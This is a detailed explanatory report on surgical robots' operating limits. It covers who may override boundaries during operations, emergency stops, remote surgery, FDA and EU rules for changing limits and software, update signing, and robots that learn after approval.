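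These recommended ranges are less strict than a validated range should be, since the guide lets the surgeon depart from them when the patient needs it. The same software also has a hard limit: it accepts only thigh and shin components of compatible sizes, whatever the surgeon prefers.

Revisions can also interact. The guide recommends tilting each component by no more than 2 degrees in the bow-legged direction, and the whole leg by no more than 3. If the surgeon tilts both components by 2 degrees, each is within its range but the leg is tilted by 4. The software should therefore repeat every check after any revision, including checks on values the surgeon did not change. Even then, the software may give no warning only because it has too little data. For example, Mako's software warns if a cut is likely to notch the front of the thigh bone, but it cannot predict notching if the CT scan ends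 too low on the bone.

Nobody in the operating room, however senior, knows how the robot will behave outside its validated range, because it hasn't been tested there. Stryker warns that using Mako for an unintended purpose or with an unsupported implant may cause serious or fatal injury. The surgeon may still be right that the patient needs the movement, and should then make it by hand. Manufacturers expect this to happen sometimes. The manual for another knee robot, Zimmer Biomet's *ROSA Knee with OptimiZe User Manual Surgical Technique*, has a section on reverting to standard instruments.

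This rule may sometimes require the less accurate method. If the validated range ends at 9 mm, a robot cutting at 9.5 mm may well be more accurate than a person with a saw. But a robot's performance can change abruptly and without warning, for example when a joint reaches the end of its travel, whereas surgeons have training and results for cutting by hand. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* argues that anyone who uses these robots should also be fully qualified to operate without them. If surgeons keep needing 9.5 mm, the manufacturer should test the robot at that setting. Where nobody can take over by hand, as in radiotherapy, the only safe response is to stop and plan again.

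A doubtful boundary is the case most easily mistaken for a bad plan. Suppose a knock has turned the bone markers by 3 degrees. The saw now stops about 2 mm too high at 40 mm to one side of the axis, and cuts about 2 mm too low at 40 mm to the other side. The surgeon, working on the high side, sees bone that should have been removed and asks for a cut 2 mm deeper. Lowering the whole plan by 2 mm would correct the high side but leave the low side about 4 mm too deep.

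The team should therefore check the landmarks before treating any request as a change of plan. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* names loose markers as a threat to accuracy. According to Stryker, if Mako's markers move too fast, for instance because the leg has slipped, the system automatically cuts power to the saw, sounds a warning and removes the boundary until the leg is steady. The team should never be able to bypass a failed landmark check just by confirming a prompt, because confirming it doesn't correct the boundary's position.

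In an emergency, the team needs to be able to stop the robot and move it out of the way. On Mako, one press of the emergency stop locks the joints, and a separate button releases the brakes so that people can move the arm. Restarting is slower because someone has to turn the stop button to free it and then hold down another button until the brakes release. The Mako guide warns that the arm may move when they do, so a person should be holding it. Senhance attaches each instrument to its arm with a magnetic adaptor that the team can detach quickly.

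### An authorisation sequence

Existing devices carry out some of the steps that a full authorisation would need. In the table below, steps marked "proposal" go beyond the practices described so far.

| Step | What happens | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The tool stays still and stops cutting or heating | Mako cuts power to the saw before it lifts the boundary |
| State the reason | The surgeon says which of the four situations applies | Proposal |
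| Identify the person | The system records who is asking and checks that they are entitled to | Proposal |
| Name the new limit | The screen shows the change in millimetres, degrees or newtons | Mako's planning software shows depths and angles |
| Confirm | A second person reads the change back and the surgeon approves it | On Mako, a company specialist runs the software under the surgeon's direction; the read-back is a proposal |
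| Bound it | The permission covers one tool, one place and a set time | Proposal |
| Log it | The system stores the request, the reason and the result | Proposal |
| Restore the old limit | The exception ends without anybody having to remember it | Mako can re-engage a boundary that it dropped in mid-cut |

The system has to ask for the surgeon's reason early, because the next step depends on it. If the surgeon answers "the boundary looks wrong", the system should go straight to a landmark check without offering a new limit. A short list of spoken reasons would work better than a text box, since the surgeon is wearing sterile gloves and holding an instrument.

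Gloves also make it harder to identify the person. A surgeon cannot type a password without leaving the sterile field, and a login from the start of the operation shows only who was there then. The surgeon could instead make the request aloud, and a nurse outside the sterile field could enter it under both their names. This also provides the read-back. "Two millimetres deeper, shin bone, inner side" is easy to check, and someone may notice a slip such as "outer side" before the saw moves. How often a second person catches such slips has to be measured, and confirmations given by habit may catch very few.

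The last step, restoring the original limit, depends on what the surgeon has authorised. A revised plan replaces the old one for the rest of the operation, so there is nothing to restore. A temporary exception, such as permission to reach behind a protected duct once, should expire. Otherwise the gap in the robot's envelope could stay open until the end of the operation after everyone has forgotten about it.

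### Bleeding behind a forbidden region

The sequence might take half a minute, which hardly matters if a saw is resting in a bone. Suppose instead that a surgeon is removing a gallbladder with a console robot that enforces a forbidden region around the main bile duct. (The robot and all the figures here are invented.) A clip slips off the artery to the gallbladder, and blood wells up from behind the forbidden region at 300 ml a minute. The surgeon tries to push a grasper through the region to pinch the vessel, but the robot blocks the movement.

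An adult has roughly five litres of blood. A patient bleeding at 300 ml a minute would lose 150 ml during half a minute of authorisation. Taking the instruments out and opening the abdomen might take five minutes, during which the patient would lose 1.5 litres, so continuing by hand is a poor answer. Stopping the robot doesn't help either, because the harm comes from the bleeding.

Within the existing envelope, the surgeon can press gauze against the tissue in front of the region, the assistant can suck away the blood, and the anaesthetist can prepare for a larger blood loss. If this controls the bleeding, the team has time for the ordinary sequence.

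If it does not, the request should be split in two. Pinching the vessel with a blunt grasper is fairly easy to undo, but placing a clip is not. A surgeon who clips blindly into a pool of blood may close the main bile duct, which is the injury the forbidden region is there to prevent. The robot should allow the grasper in but keep clips, scissors and heat disabled until the surgeon can see the vessel.

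Most of the authorisation can happen before the first incision. At the briefing, the surgeon could approve a rescue exception that lets a blunt instrument enter the region at no more than 10 mm/s and 2 newtons for 60 seconds at a time. During the bleed, the surgeon only has to report the bleeding and ask for the exception by name. The assistant confirms it, and the system logs the rest automatically. The force limit matters a great deal because blood on the camera may prevent the software from locating the duct, while a force sensor at the tip would still work.

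Restoring the old limit as soon as the 60 seconds run out can be dangerous, because the grasper may be 5 mm inside the forbidden region and holding the artery shut. The safety filter described earlier requires d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*, and *h* is now −5 mm. With *γ* at 4 per second, *h* must rise at 20 mm/s or faster, so the filter would drive the grasper out of the region and off the artery. When the exception expires, the robot should therefore block any further advance but let the instrument stay where it is until the surgeon withdraws it.

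The same bleed during a knee replacement, from a vessel behind the joint, calls for a much simpler response. The wound is already open and a bone saw can't control the bleeding, so the team should stop the robot, move the arm away and treat the vessel directly.

### The surgeon's judgement and the limit

The best argument for letting the surgeon pass the limit is that the surgeon can see things the model leaves out. The TSolution One's plan contains bones and implants but no ligaments under tension, and the mill would cut through soft tissue in its path. Jones and Bramstedt (2026) argue in *The Bot is Up!* that the surgeon must always be able to intervene and to override or stop the robot, because the surgeon remains accountable for the operation. In one of their fictional cases, a highly automated robot completes its planned surgery with no surgeon watching and misses a treatable tumour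 next to the target. A person looking at the tissue might have noticed that the plan was no longer right.

However, their argument covers both stopping a robot and overriding its limits, and accountability is a weaker reason for allowing the second. A surgeon who stops a robot is taking over from a machine that may be wrong, while one who overrides a boundary is making the robot do something it would otherwise be prevented from doing. Being answerable for an injury doesn't make the surgeon any more likely to be right about the movement. Jones and Bramstedt also describe their framework as an ethical scaffold and not a set of engineering solutions, so it doesn't specify which limits surgeons should be able to override.

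On the other hand, a limit is most useful when surgeons are mistaken, tired or in a hurry, which is also when they are likely to ask for an exception. A surgeon who has confused two ducts feels as sure as one who has identified them correctly, so if confidence were enough to override the limit, it would not prevent the errors it was meant to prevent.

Whether to permit the movement depends on how likely a mistake is and on what a refusal costs. Let *p* be the probability that the request is a mistake, *H* the harm if a mistaken movement goes ahead, and *C* the harm of refusing a movement that the patient needs. Permitting the request has an expected harm of *pH*, and refusing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. Permitting is better if

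*p* < *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the robot refuses a movement during a knee replacement, the surgeon usually has to finish by hand, which takes longer. If a cut artery is 100 times as bad as that delay, the robot should permit the movement only if the chance of a mistake is below about 1%. In the gallbladder example, refusing a needed movement might be half as bad as injuring the duct, which raises the threshold to about 33%. Nobody can measure the chance of a mistake during an operation, but the comparison explains why a rule that suits a bone saw may be wrong for a console robot.

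The consequences of finishing by hand are fairly well documented for hip replacements. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyses 521 reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2021. Surgeons converted to manual technique in 71 of them (13.6%), and no team cancelled an operation. The 146 reported delays averaged 17.9 minutes and ranged from 1 to 60. Because the reports cover only adverse events, they don't show how often robotic operations end in conversion. Still, an average delay of under 20 minutes suggests that *C* is small for most hip replacements.

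The formula holds only if a refusal prevents the mistake, but a surgeon with an ordinary saw within reach can make the same wrong cut by hand. If that happens half the time, refusal prevents only half the harm, and the threshold in the knee example doubles to about 2%. A refusal still reliably creates a pause, which the team can use to check the landmarks.

### When stopping does harm

A natural rule would let anyone reduce the robot's movement without permission but require authorisation to extend it, although this fails when the patient depends on what the robot is doing. The rule is easy to remember, and it delays the changes where mistakes are usually worse.

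Abandoning a bone mill is one example. Liow and colleagues report that surgeons at their centre aborted 10% of robotic knee replacements, and that as many as 3.2% of patients needed early revision surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. One patient's shin component was too far to the outer side and had to be revised 20 months later. The percentages fit a group of about 31 patients, in which 3.2% would be one person, so the result is a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate of the rate.

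It also matters how far the operation has got. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* summarises a study of ROBODOC, the TSolution One's predecessor, in which surgeons abandoned 22 robotic procedures:

| Stage | Abandoned procedures |
|---|---|
| During planning | 2 |
| After anaesthesia, before the incision | 5 |
| After exposing the joint, before milling | 5 |
| After milling began | 10 |

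Abandoning the robot during planning costs the patient little, but after milling has begun the surgeon has to fit manual guides to bone that the robot has partly shaped. (The overall rate is unclear. The review lists 62 robotic knee replacements, which would make it 35%, while Liow and colleagues cite the same study for a rate of 22%.)

Recovering from a stop can also take considerable work. *Evidence for robots* describes a study of ROBODOC hip replacements in which the technical complications included milling stops that forced the team to repeat the registration. Any error in the second registration leaves a step between the surfaces milled before and after the stop.

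Withdrawing the instrument is riskier still. A grasper holding an artery shut has to stay closed and in place. Pulling out a grasper that has closed on bowel may tear the bowel, and a needle halfway through a stitch can cut tissue whichever way it moves. Even on Mako, pressing the brake release frees the arm but doesn't ensure that the blade is clear of the patient.

The rule works better if it applies to energy rather than movement. Mako's Free Mode lets the saw move further, but it is safe enough without authorisation because the blade has already stopped. Switching off a blade or beam rarely harms anyone, so an emergency stop should turn off cutting and freeze the arm while keeping the jaws closed on whatever they hold. Anyone in the room should be able to trigger it. Opening the jaws, pulling the instrument out or releasing the brakes should also be quick, but somebody who can see the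 instrument's tip should decide when to do it.

Sometimes, though, holding still is the danger, such as when an arm is pressing on the patient's chest. The person at the bedside must then be able to move the arm away without waiting for the surgeon at the console. The team can make this safer by agreeing beforehand which instruments someone has to check before an arm moves.

### Whose word counts

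The lead surgeon is the obvious person to authorise an extension, because the surgeon knows the purpose of the operation and is responsible for it. With a handheld saw, the surgeon also has the best view of the tool. At a console, the surgeon has the best view only inside the patient.

A bedside surgeon or assistant can see the arms, the ports and the patient's body, so they should have a say in movements that affect them. If the console surgeon asks for more reach and an arm would have to swing towards the patient's face, the robot should move only if the assistant also agrees. The assistant should be able to stop the robot without the console surgeon's agreement, but not to open a boundary inside the patient. Senhance gives the bedside team a monitor showing the surgeon's view inside the patient, which helps them judge whether a stop would interrupt something important.

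Company representatives have a larger role than most patients probably expect. On Mako, a product specialist collects landmarks on the CT scan for the surgeon to review, operates the software during surgery under the surgeon's direction, and can re-enable the arm after an emergency stop. Liow and colleagues report that a company employee has to be on site to control the TSolution One and correct its errors. These representatives often know the robot better than anyone else in the room, and a surgeon facing an unfamiliar error message may do what they suggest.

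The company's specialist knows the device but not the patient. The specialist can reasonably enter a change, explain what an error means and say that a request is outside the validated range, but only a clinician responsible for the patient should authorise the change. The specialist may also find it harder to recommend giving up, because the company would prefer its robot to finish the operation. It helps if the log records separately who entered a change and who approved it. The specialist should also be free to stop the robot, and after a technical fault the surgeon should not be able to order a restart until the specialist has explained the fault.

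A remote surgeon's authority depends on a connection that can fail. In March 2026, Prokar Dasgupta operated from London on a patient in Gibraltar. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports that Gibraltar's health authority said the operation had gone well, but that the public announcements did not describe the backup protocol. The case therefore shows that the link worked, but not how the two teams would have handled a lost connection.

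Professional guidance covers that situation in general terms. According to Libnanews, a July 2026 consensus from the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association calls for a qualified practitioner at the patient's side, along with operating-room staff and an anaesthesia professional. Before the operation, the teams should agree who decides for each type of problem and what people and equipment the hospital must have ready. They may have to suspend the remote operation, continue it on site or switch to another approach. A backup connection makes an interruption less likely but doesn't replace the people on site.

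The second edition of the Japan Surgical Society's guidelines says that if the teams can no longer ensure safety, the surgeon or the local team should take the initiative and quickly decide whether to suspend or stop, following the emergency plan. Allowing either to decide is sensible because whoever notices the danger can act, but it is less helpful if they disagree. If the link breaks completely, the local team has to decide, since the surgeon can neither see nor speak to them. It is harder to settle who should decide when the link is only getting worse. If the delay between a movement and its picture grows to 250 milliseconds, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 5 mm before the remote surgeon sees it. The robot may feel slightly sluggish to the surgeon, while the person at the bedside sees the instrument overshoot.

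A workable arrangement would let either side stop the robot and require both to agree before it goes past a limit. If the link fails, any exception granted to the remote surgeon should lapse in the one-way manner described above, because that surgeon can no longer see the tool. The local surgeon should then make a new decision, and must be competent to finish the operation with the equipment in the room. If no such surgeon is available, the team and the patient should know before the first incision. The July consensus calls for consent that covers the teams and their roles, the risks of the connection, the alternatives and the emergency plan. Neither the consensus nor the Japanese guidelines settle legal liability across countries, but the Japanese guidelines propose that the sites document in advance how they share responsibility.

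## Who may change the limits between operations?

A surgeon who revises a plan during an operation changes it for one patient. Other changes affect every later patient, and people make them when nobody is on the table. A hospital edits a setting, for example, or a company engineer installs new software overnight. Different people control different layers of the envelope:

| Layer | Example | Who may change it | What check applies | What record remains |
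|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design limits | The greatest force the robot will ever apply | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's tests, plus the regulator's review if the change is significant | The design file and any regulatory submission |
| Site settings | A lower force limit for one hospital, or the list of surgeons with logins | The hospital, within the range the manufacturer allows | Local approval, which varies between hospitals | The settings log and the hospital's policy |
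| Patient plan | The depth of a cut through the shin bone | The surgeon | The software's range checks and the surgeon's approval | The patient's record and the robot's log |
| Software updates | A new version of the program that finds a boundary | The manufacturer, with the hospital agreeing when to install it | Tests before release, plus the regulator's review or a plan cleared in advance | The version history and the service record |

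Design limits, site settings and the patient plan should nest. For a force limit, the robot should enforce the lowest of the three:

limit enforced = min(design limit, site limit, plan limit)

If the design allows 6 newtons, the hospital allows 5 and the surgeon's plan allows 4, the robot stops at 4. If the surgeon types 40 by mistake, the hospital's setting still holds the robot to 5. Hospitals cap doses on infusion pumps in a similar way.

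A lower limit isn't always safer, though. In the earlier example of a bleeding artery, the surgeon had approved a rescue exception of 2 newtons, which a hospital-wide cap of 1 newton would have blocked.

A software update can affect all the other layers at once. It may change a design limit, reset the hospital's settings to factory values or change how the robot interprets a saved plan. A sensible hospital would therefore save its settings before an update and compare them afterwards.

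Hospital rules are probably the least uniform layer. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Robotic assisted surgery* (2025) notes that England and Northern Ireland have no national strategy, so robot use often depends on local availability or on local policies about which specialties get access. The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh's *Development of new robotic surgical services* calls robust local protocols essential at each hospital. Two hospitals with the same robot may therefore have quite different rules about who can log in and what they can adjust.

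A hospital should not alter the design limits itself. Under US rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications counts as a remanufacturer and takes on a manufacturer's duties. EU device law has a similar rule. A hospital engineer who raises the 6-newton limit could therefore make the hospital subject to those duties.

### When a changed limit needs a new submission

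A manufacturer whose robot reached the US market through the 510(k) pathway needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. FDA guidance on software changes, from 2017, breaks this down into questions that run roughly as follows:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
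2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA cleared?
3. Does it create a new risk of significant harm, or a new way for such harm to happen?
4. Does it add or alter a safeguard against significant harm?
5. Could it significantly affect how well the device does what it is for?

If the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, the manufacturer does not need to make a new submission. Otherwise, a yes to any of the remaining questions normally means that it does. If every answer is no, the manufacturer keeps a written record of its reasoning and releases the change. The manufacturer answers these questions itself, so the FDA may not see a wrong answer until an inspection or an injury.

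Question 4 covers most changes to a hard limit, because a hard limit is usually a safeguard. Changes that don't alter any limit are easier to misjudge. For example, an update might add image processing that raises the robot's delay from 50 to 100 milliseconds. The tool in the earlier example, moving at 20 mm/s, would then need 3 mm to stop instead of 2 mm, so it might cross a boundary that the update didn't change.

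The type of operation a robot is cleared for is also a limit. Shapiro and Mullen (2021) observe in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* that the FDA had begun clearing novel surgical robots for specific uses rather than as general tools. They object that this treats robots almost like therapies that are responsible for long-term outcomes. The practice is useful for setting operating envelopes because someone has to consider whether limits chosen for one operation suit another. For example, a force that is harmless on the bowel wall may be too much for a small vein.

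A manufacturer's internal records matter more if the regulator sees only some of the changes. The FDA's amended manufacturing rules for devices took effect on 2 February 2026. They now incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Information for Certain Premarket Submission Reviews*. The standard requires a manufacturer to review, verify and approve a design change before putting it into effect, and to keep records of these steps.

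### What a change control plan may contain

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave the agency explicit power to clear such plans in December 2022. FDA guidance for AI software divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, specific enough for someone to verify
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass marks set in advance and a procedure for releasing the update
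- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the manufacturer then documents internally any changes that fall within the plan, while changes outside it need a focused review or a new submission.

The law also limits how far successive changes can move a device away from what the FDA reviewed. Another manufacturer claiming that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan.

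Such plans already appear in the names of device types. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log kept by the agency's device centre, lists a June 2026 classification for machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images "With Predetermined Change Control Plan". A doctor can compare those measurements with the image, but a boundary-finding program on a robot leaves less time for checking. RAPS (2025) reported that the trade association AdvaMed and the device maker Abbott both asked the FDA in December 2025 to prioritise guidance on these plans.

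### A force limit and a retrained boundary

Two hypothetical changes to the same console robot show how such a plan is useful. In one, surgeons complain that the robot stops when they lift a heavy organ, so the manufacturer wants to raise the force limit from 4 to 6 newtons. In the other, the manufacturer wants to retrain the software that finds the main bile duct in the camera image and places a forbidden region around it.

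Raising the force limit means editing one number, but the effect on patients could be large. Suppose the force needed to tear the most delicate tissue in the area varies between patients, with a normal distribution, a mean of 10 newtons and a standard deviation of 2 newtons. The old limit is 4 newtons, three standard deviations below the mean, so the robot's full permitted force would tear tissue in about 0.13% of patients. The new limit is 6 newtons, two standard deviations below the mean, and full force would tear tissue in about 2.3% of patients, or 17 times as many.

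The change alters a safeguard against significant harm, so the manufacturer should expect to make a new submission, though it may not need a clinical trial. Intuitive submitted bench tests and no clinical data when it changed the force-sensing instruments for its da Vinci robot, according to Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments*, a summary of the clearance. The changes included a modified design, new software and more uses per instrument.

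A force limit would rely on the same kind of sensor, so a longer working life would also need testing. If a worn sensor reads 10% low, a robot that enforces a 6-newton limit will allow about 6.7 newtons.

The manufacturer could try to avoid a submission by raising the limit in small steps. Eight increases of 5% would raise a 4-newton limit to 5.9 newtons, though each increase looks minor. The FDA's guidance prevents this by having manufacturers compare the changed device with the last cleared version, so that the increases are counted together.

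Retraining the boundary software changes no number in the list of limits. The forbidden region still extends 3 mm from the duct. But the software now draws the duct slightly differently in every patient, and no engineer can read off where. The manufacturer has to compare the two versions on images from patients that neither has seen, with outlines by experienced surgeons as the reference:

| Result on 400 test patients (invented) | Old version | New version |
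|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.5 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Patients with an error above 3 mm | 8 (2%) | 14 (3.5%) |

The new version is more accurate on average, but it more often makes errors of more than 3 mm, which use up the whole margin. It would still pass under a plan that set a pass mark only for the average error. Over 100,000 operations, it would misplace the boundary by more than the margin in 1,500 additional patients.

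However, the difference between 8 and 14 could be due to chance. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3.5% with 80% probability would take nearly 2,000 patients for each version, or perhaps fewer if both versions were tested on the same patients. The plan therefore has to fix the size of the test as well as the pass marks. It should also require new test patients for later rounds, since a manufacturer that keeps retraining against the same 400 will eventually fit the software to them.

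A change control plan is more useful for retraining software than for changing the force limit. The manufacturer can test the whole range from 4 to 6 newtons today and ask the FDA to clear it, so it would gain little from a plan. The retrained software doesn't exist yet, so the FDA can only agree in advance on how the manufacturer must test it. The plan should still cover only a narrow task. A plan written for adults and the old camera would not cover a new type of camera or use in children.

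### The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots

The FDA posted its draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by Medmarc, which insures device companies, says this is apparently the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre. Such robots had by then been in US operating rooms for more than 30 years. FDA guidance gives recommendations that don't bind manufacturers by themselves, and a draft may still change.

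According to Medmarc, the draft recommends non-clinical and clinical tests for teleoperated, software-controlled robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. Besides latency and motion control, Kelly lists visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. Visualisation determines whether the surgeon can see a limit fail, while wireless links and cybersecurity affect who can change the limit.

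The scope leaves out several of the robots for which an envelope matters most:

| Type of robot | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Console in the same operating room as the patient | Covered |
| Console somewhere else | Outside, though some recommendations may be relevant |
| Autonomous robot | Outside, though some recommendations may be relevant |
| Robot that guides catheters inside vessels | Outside |

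A knee saw held by the surgeon is also not teleoperated, so going by Medmarc's description, the draft may not cover it either. The draft would then apply mainly to robots that a surgeon steers continuously, which depend least on their limits.

The FDA's December workshop covers autonomous and remotely operated robots. The announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, regulatory specialists, healthcare providers, patients and the general public to describe their experiences. According to Medmarc, the agenda includes terminology, technical considerations, likely benefits and risks, and future policy for robots still in development. Terminology matters because a rule that applies "from level 3 upwards" would be hard to enforce while published ratings of the same robots disagree.

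Some of those robots may arrive soon. In August 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. The FDA had listed robotically assisted surgical devices among its guidance topics for fiscal 2026 and published the draft guidance six days before that year ended. The journalist Nick Paul Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that surgical robots are again an FDA priority for fiscal 2027.

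### Who can install a change

A robot enforces whatever limit is stored in its memory, so if an intruder or a careless technician changes a force limit from 6 newtons to 60, the control loop will enforce 60 just as reliably. Enforcing a safe limit therefore includes protecting the stored value from such changes.

Manufacturers usually protect updates with a digital signature. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a code from the update file, and the robot uses the matching public key to check the code against the file. If anyone has altered even one digit, the check fails and the robot rejects the file. A valid signature proves that the update came from the manufacturer and has not changed since it was signed, but the manufacturer can still sign an unsafe limit by mistake. The engineer who writes a change to a limit should therefore not be able to sign it alone.

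Remote access needs its own restriction. Innolitics' *K202968* (2020), a summary of a clearance for the da Vinci's networking equipment, says that remote access reaches only the system's logs and diagnostic data and cannot control surgical functions. The equipment includes a firewall, and Intuitive tested the wireless link for interference in a simulated operating room. This restriction lets a specialist diagnose faults remotely, and it should prevent someone with only a stolen password from moving the robot's arms.

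Since 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to plan for security flaws, to provide updates and to list the software components in the device. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* recommends what to document and replaces a version from June 2025. Manufacturers often fall short. At a meeting in December 2025, FDA staff named the common faults in submissions, which Health-ISAC (2025), a group that shares information on security threats to healthcare, summarises as follows:

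- poor analysis of how an attacker might get in
- incomplete risk assessments
- missing or outdated component lists
- weak penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device
- too little detail about the security design

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on surgical robots, make the draft consistent with the agency's other guidance, and answer questions about animal tests and simulation. The request for consistency is reasonable, because if two FDA documents describe the same security test differently, a manufacturer may spend months satisfying both without making the robot any safer. Weakening the requirements for protecting stored limits and update files would be a mistake, though, since every other safeguard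 in the robot relies on them.

An authentic update can still be wrong, and it can spread quickly. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* (2026), surgeons performed more than 3.1 million operations with da Vinci robots in 2025, or about 8,500 a day. If a faulty update reached all of these robots at once and injured one patient in 1,000, it would injure eight or nine people on the first day, though a real update would usually go to one model at a time. A manufacturer can limit the damage by releasing the update to a few hospitals first. Each hospital can also test the update before the next patient, for instance by driving the tool against a force gauge and checking that it stops at 6 newtons.

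### What the technical standards ask

Technical standards give manufacturers more guidance on how to justify a limit than on what the limit should be. IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. It adds requirements for these robots to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment.

Essential performance means a function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The console robot's manufacturer might decide that holding the tool within its force limit qualifies. Under the general standard, equipment must also remain safe when a single fault occurs, such as a broken sensor or a frozen processor. This is one reason for the independent safety processor described earlier. The standard does not give the permitted force on a bile duct, so the manufacturer has to work out such figures through its own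 risk analysis.

IEC/TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It divides autonomy into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring, and its main use here is to reveal changes that a list of limits would miss. Suppose an update leaves every force, speed and boundary as it was, but now has the robot pick the best of three plans, a choice the surgeon used to make. The manufacturer should repeat its risk analysis because the update removes a human check, and some of the old limits may have been acceptable only with a surgeon making that choice.

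### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses a surgical robot manufacturer's quality system and technical documents before the robot goes on sale. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about substantial changes it plans. The regulation also requires manufacturers to specify security measures for their software, including protection against unauthorised access.

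The AI Act adds duties if the robot uses AI. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Software that is trained to find a bile duct and places a forbidden region around it would very likely be high-risk. The Act would not apply to a fixed force limit of 6 newtons, because it involves no AI.

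Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
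- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The more natural reading of the Act is that it lets the designer choose whether the surgeon can pass a hard limit. A surgeon who can put the robot aside and finish by hand can already decide not to use its output, and nothing in the article requires the robot to make a movement that it cannot perform safely. The power to override still seems to conflict with hard limits when a learned program decides where the forbidden region goes, because one could argue that the region is then an output and the surgeon must be able to pass it. The argument for an override is considerably stronger for a console robot during a bleed, when finishing by hand takes minutes.

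Under the original Act, the high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices would have begun on 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have postponed them to 2 August 2028.

In December 2025, as part of a revision of the device rules, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a section of the Act under which most high-risk duties no longer apply directly. Under this proposal, Article 14 would apply to surgical robots only to the extent that the Commission wrote its requirements into the device rules. A manufacturer designing a robot today would be wise to include the oversight features anyway, because the risk analysis is likely to require most of them.

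### Robots that learn after approval

Someone decided to make each change described so far, but a robot that keeps learning in the hospital can change without such a decision. SRT-H, the experimental gallbladder robot, can learn from a person's spoken corrections. If a version in hospitals learned this way after every operation, one surgeon's habit of saying "a bit to the left" could alter what the robot does to the next surgeon's patient. Robots in different hospitals would soon behave differently, so a test of one would reveal little about the others.

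Manufacturers can avoid this by collecting recordings, retraining centrally and releasing the result as an ordinary update, which a change control plan can cover. The robot then learns in steps, and someone tests and signs off each update. A second approach is to let the robot adapt within limits that it cannot change by learning. For example, an exoskeleton can adjust its assistance to the wearer's walking while a separate program caps the torque. This works as long as the program that sets the cap does not learn.

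SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that digital surgery tools need different regulation from diagnostic ones because they guide irreversible actions in real time, when nobody has time to cross-check a wrong recommendation, and often adapt over time. The argument is strongest for actions such as clipping a duct and weaker for suggestions about where to place the camera, since the surgeon can move it back.

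Fenwick explains that the performance of unchanged software may also fall as patient populations shift or as the systems that supply its data change. If a hospital buys a new endoscope with warmer colours, a program trained on the old images may draw the duct in a slightly different place. No change procedure would have begun, because no one changed the limit or the software. A hospital should therefore treat a new camera as a change to the envelope.

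In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other open-ended output. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything. It is not about robots as such, but a robot whose instructions come from a generative model might well fall within its subject. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes its proposal to rate risk on two axes. One is the device's activity, from giving information to acting autonomously. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Applied to gallbladder surgery, the axes might give these ratings:

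| Function | Activity | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the report after the operation | Information | Usually limited |
| Colours the likely bile duct on the screen | Information | Severe |
| Recommends where to place a clip | Directs an action | Severe |
| Places the clip under supervision | Acts | Severe |

The two axes are more useful than a level of autonomy alone. A coloured overlay doesn't move anything, but it can still lead a surgeon to cut the wrong duct. An envelope can also lower a function's rating. If a hard limit keeps the robot from reaching anything vital, a wrong output has milder consequences, even though the robot acts by itself. The lower rating is justified only if the limit doesn't depend on the model that produced the output.

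The paper also explores testing these devices more like clinicians, with benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from real or realistic use. This approach could suit a robot's learned policy, which, like a trainee surgeon, cannot be tested on every possible patient. But engineers can test a fixed force limit across its whole range, so they have no reason to accept less for it.

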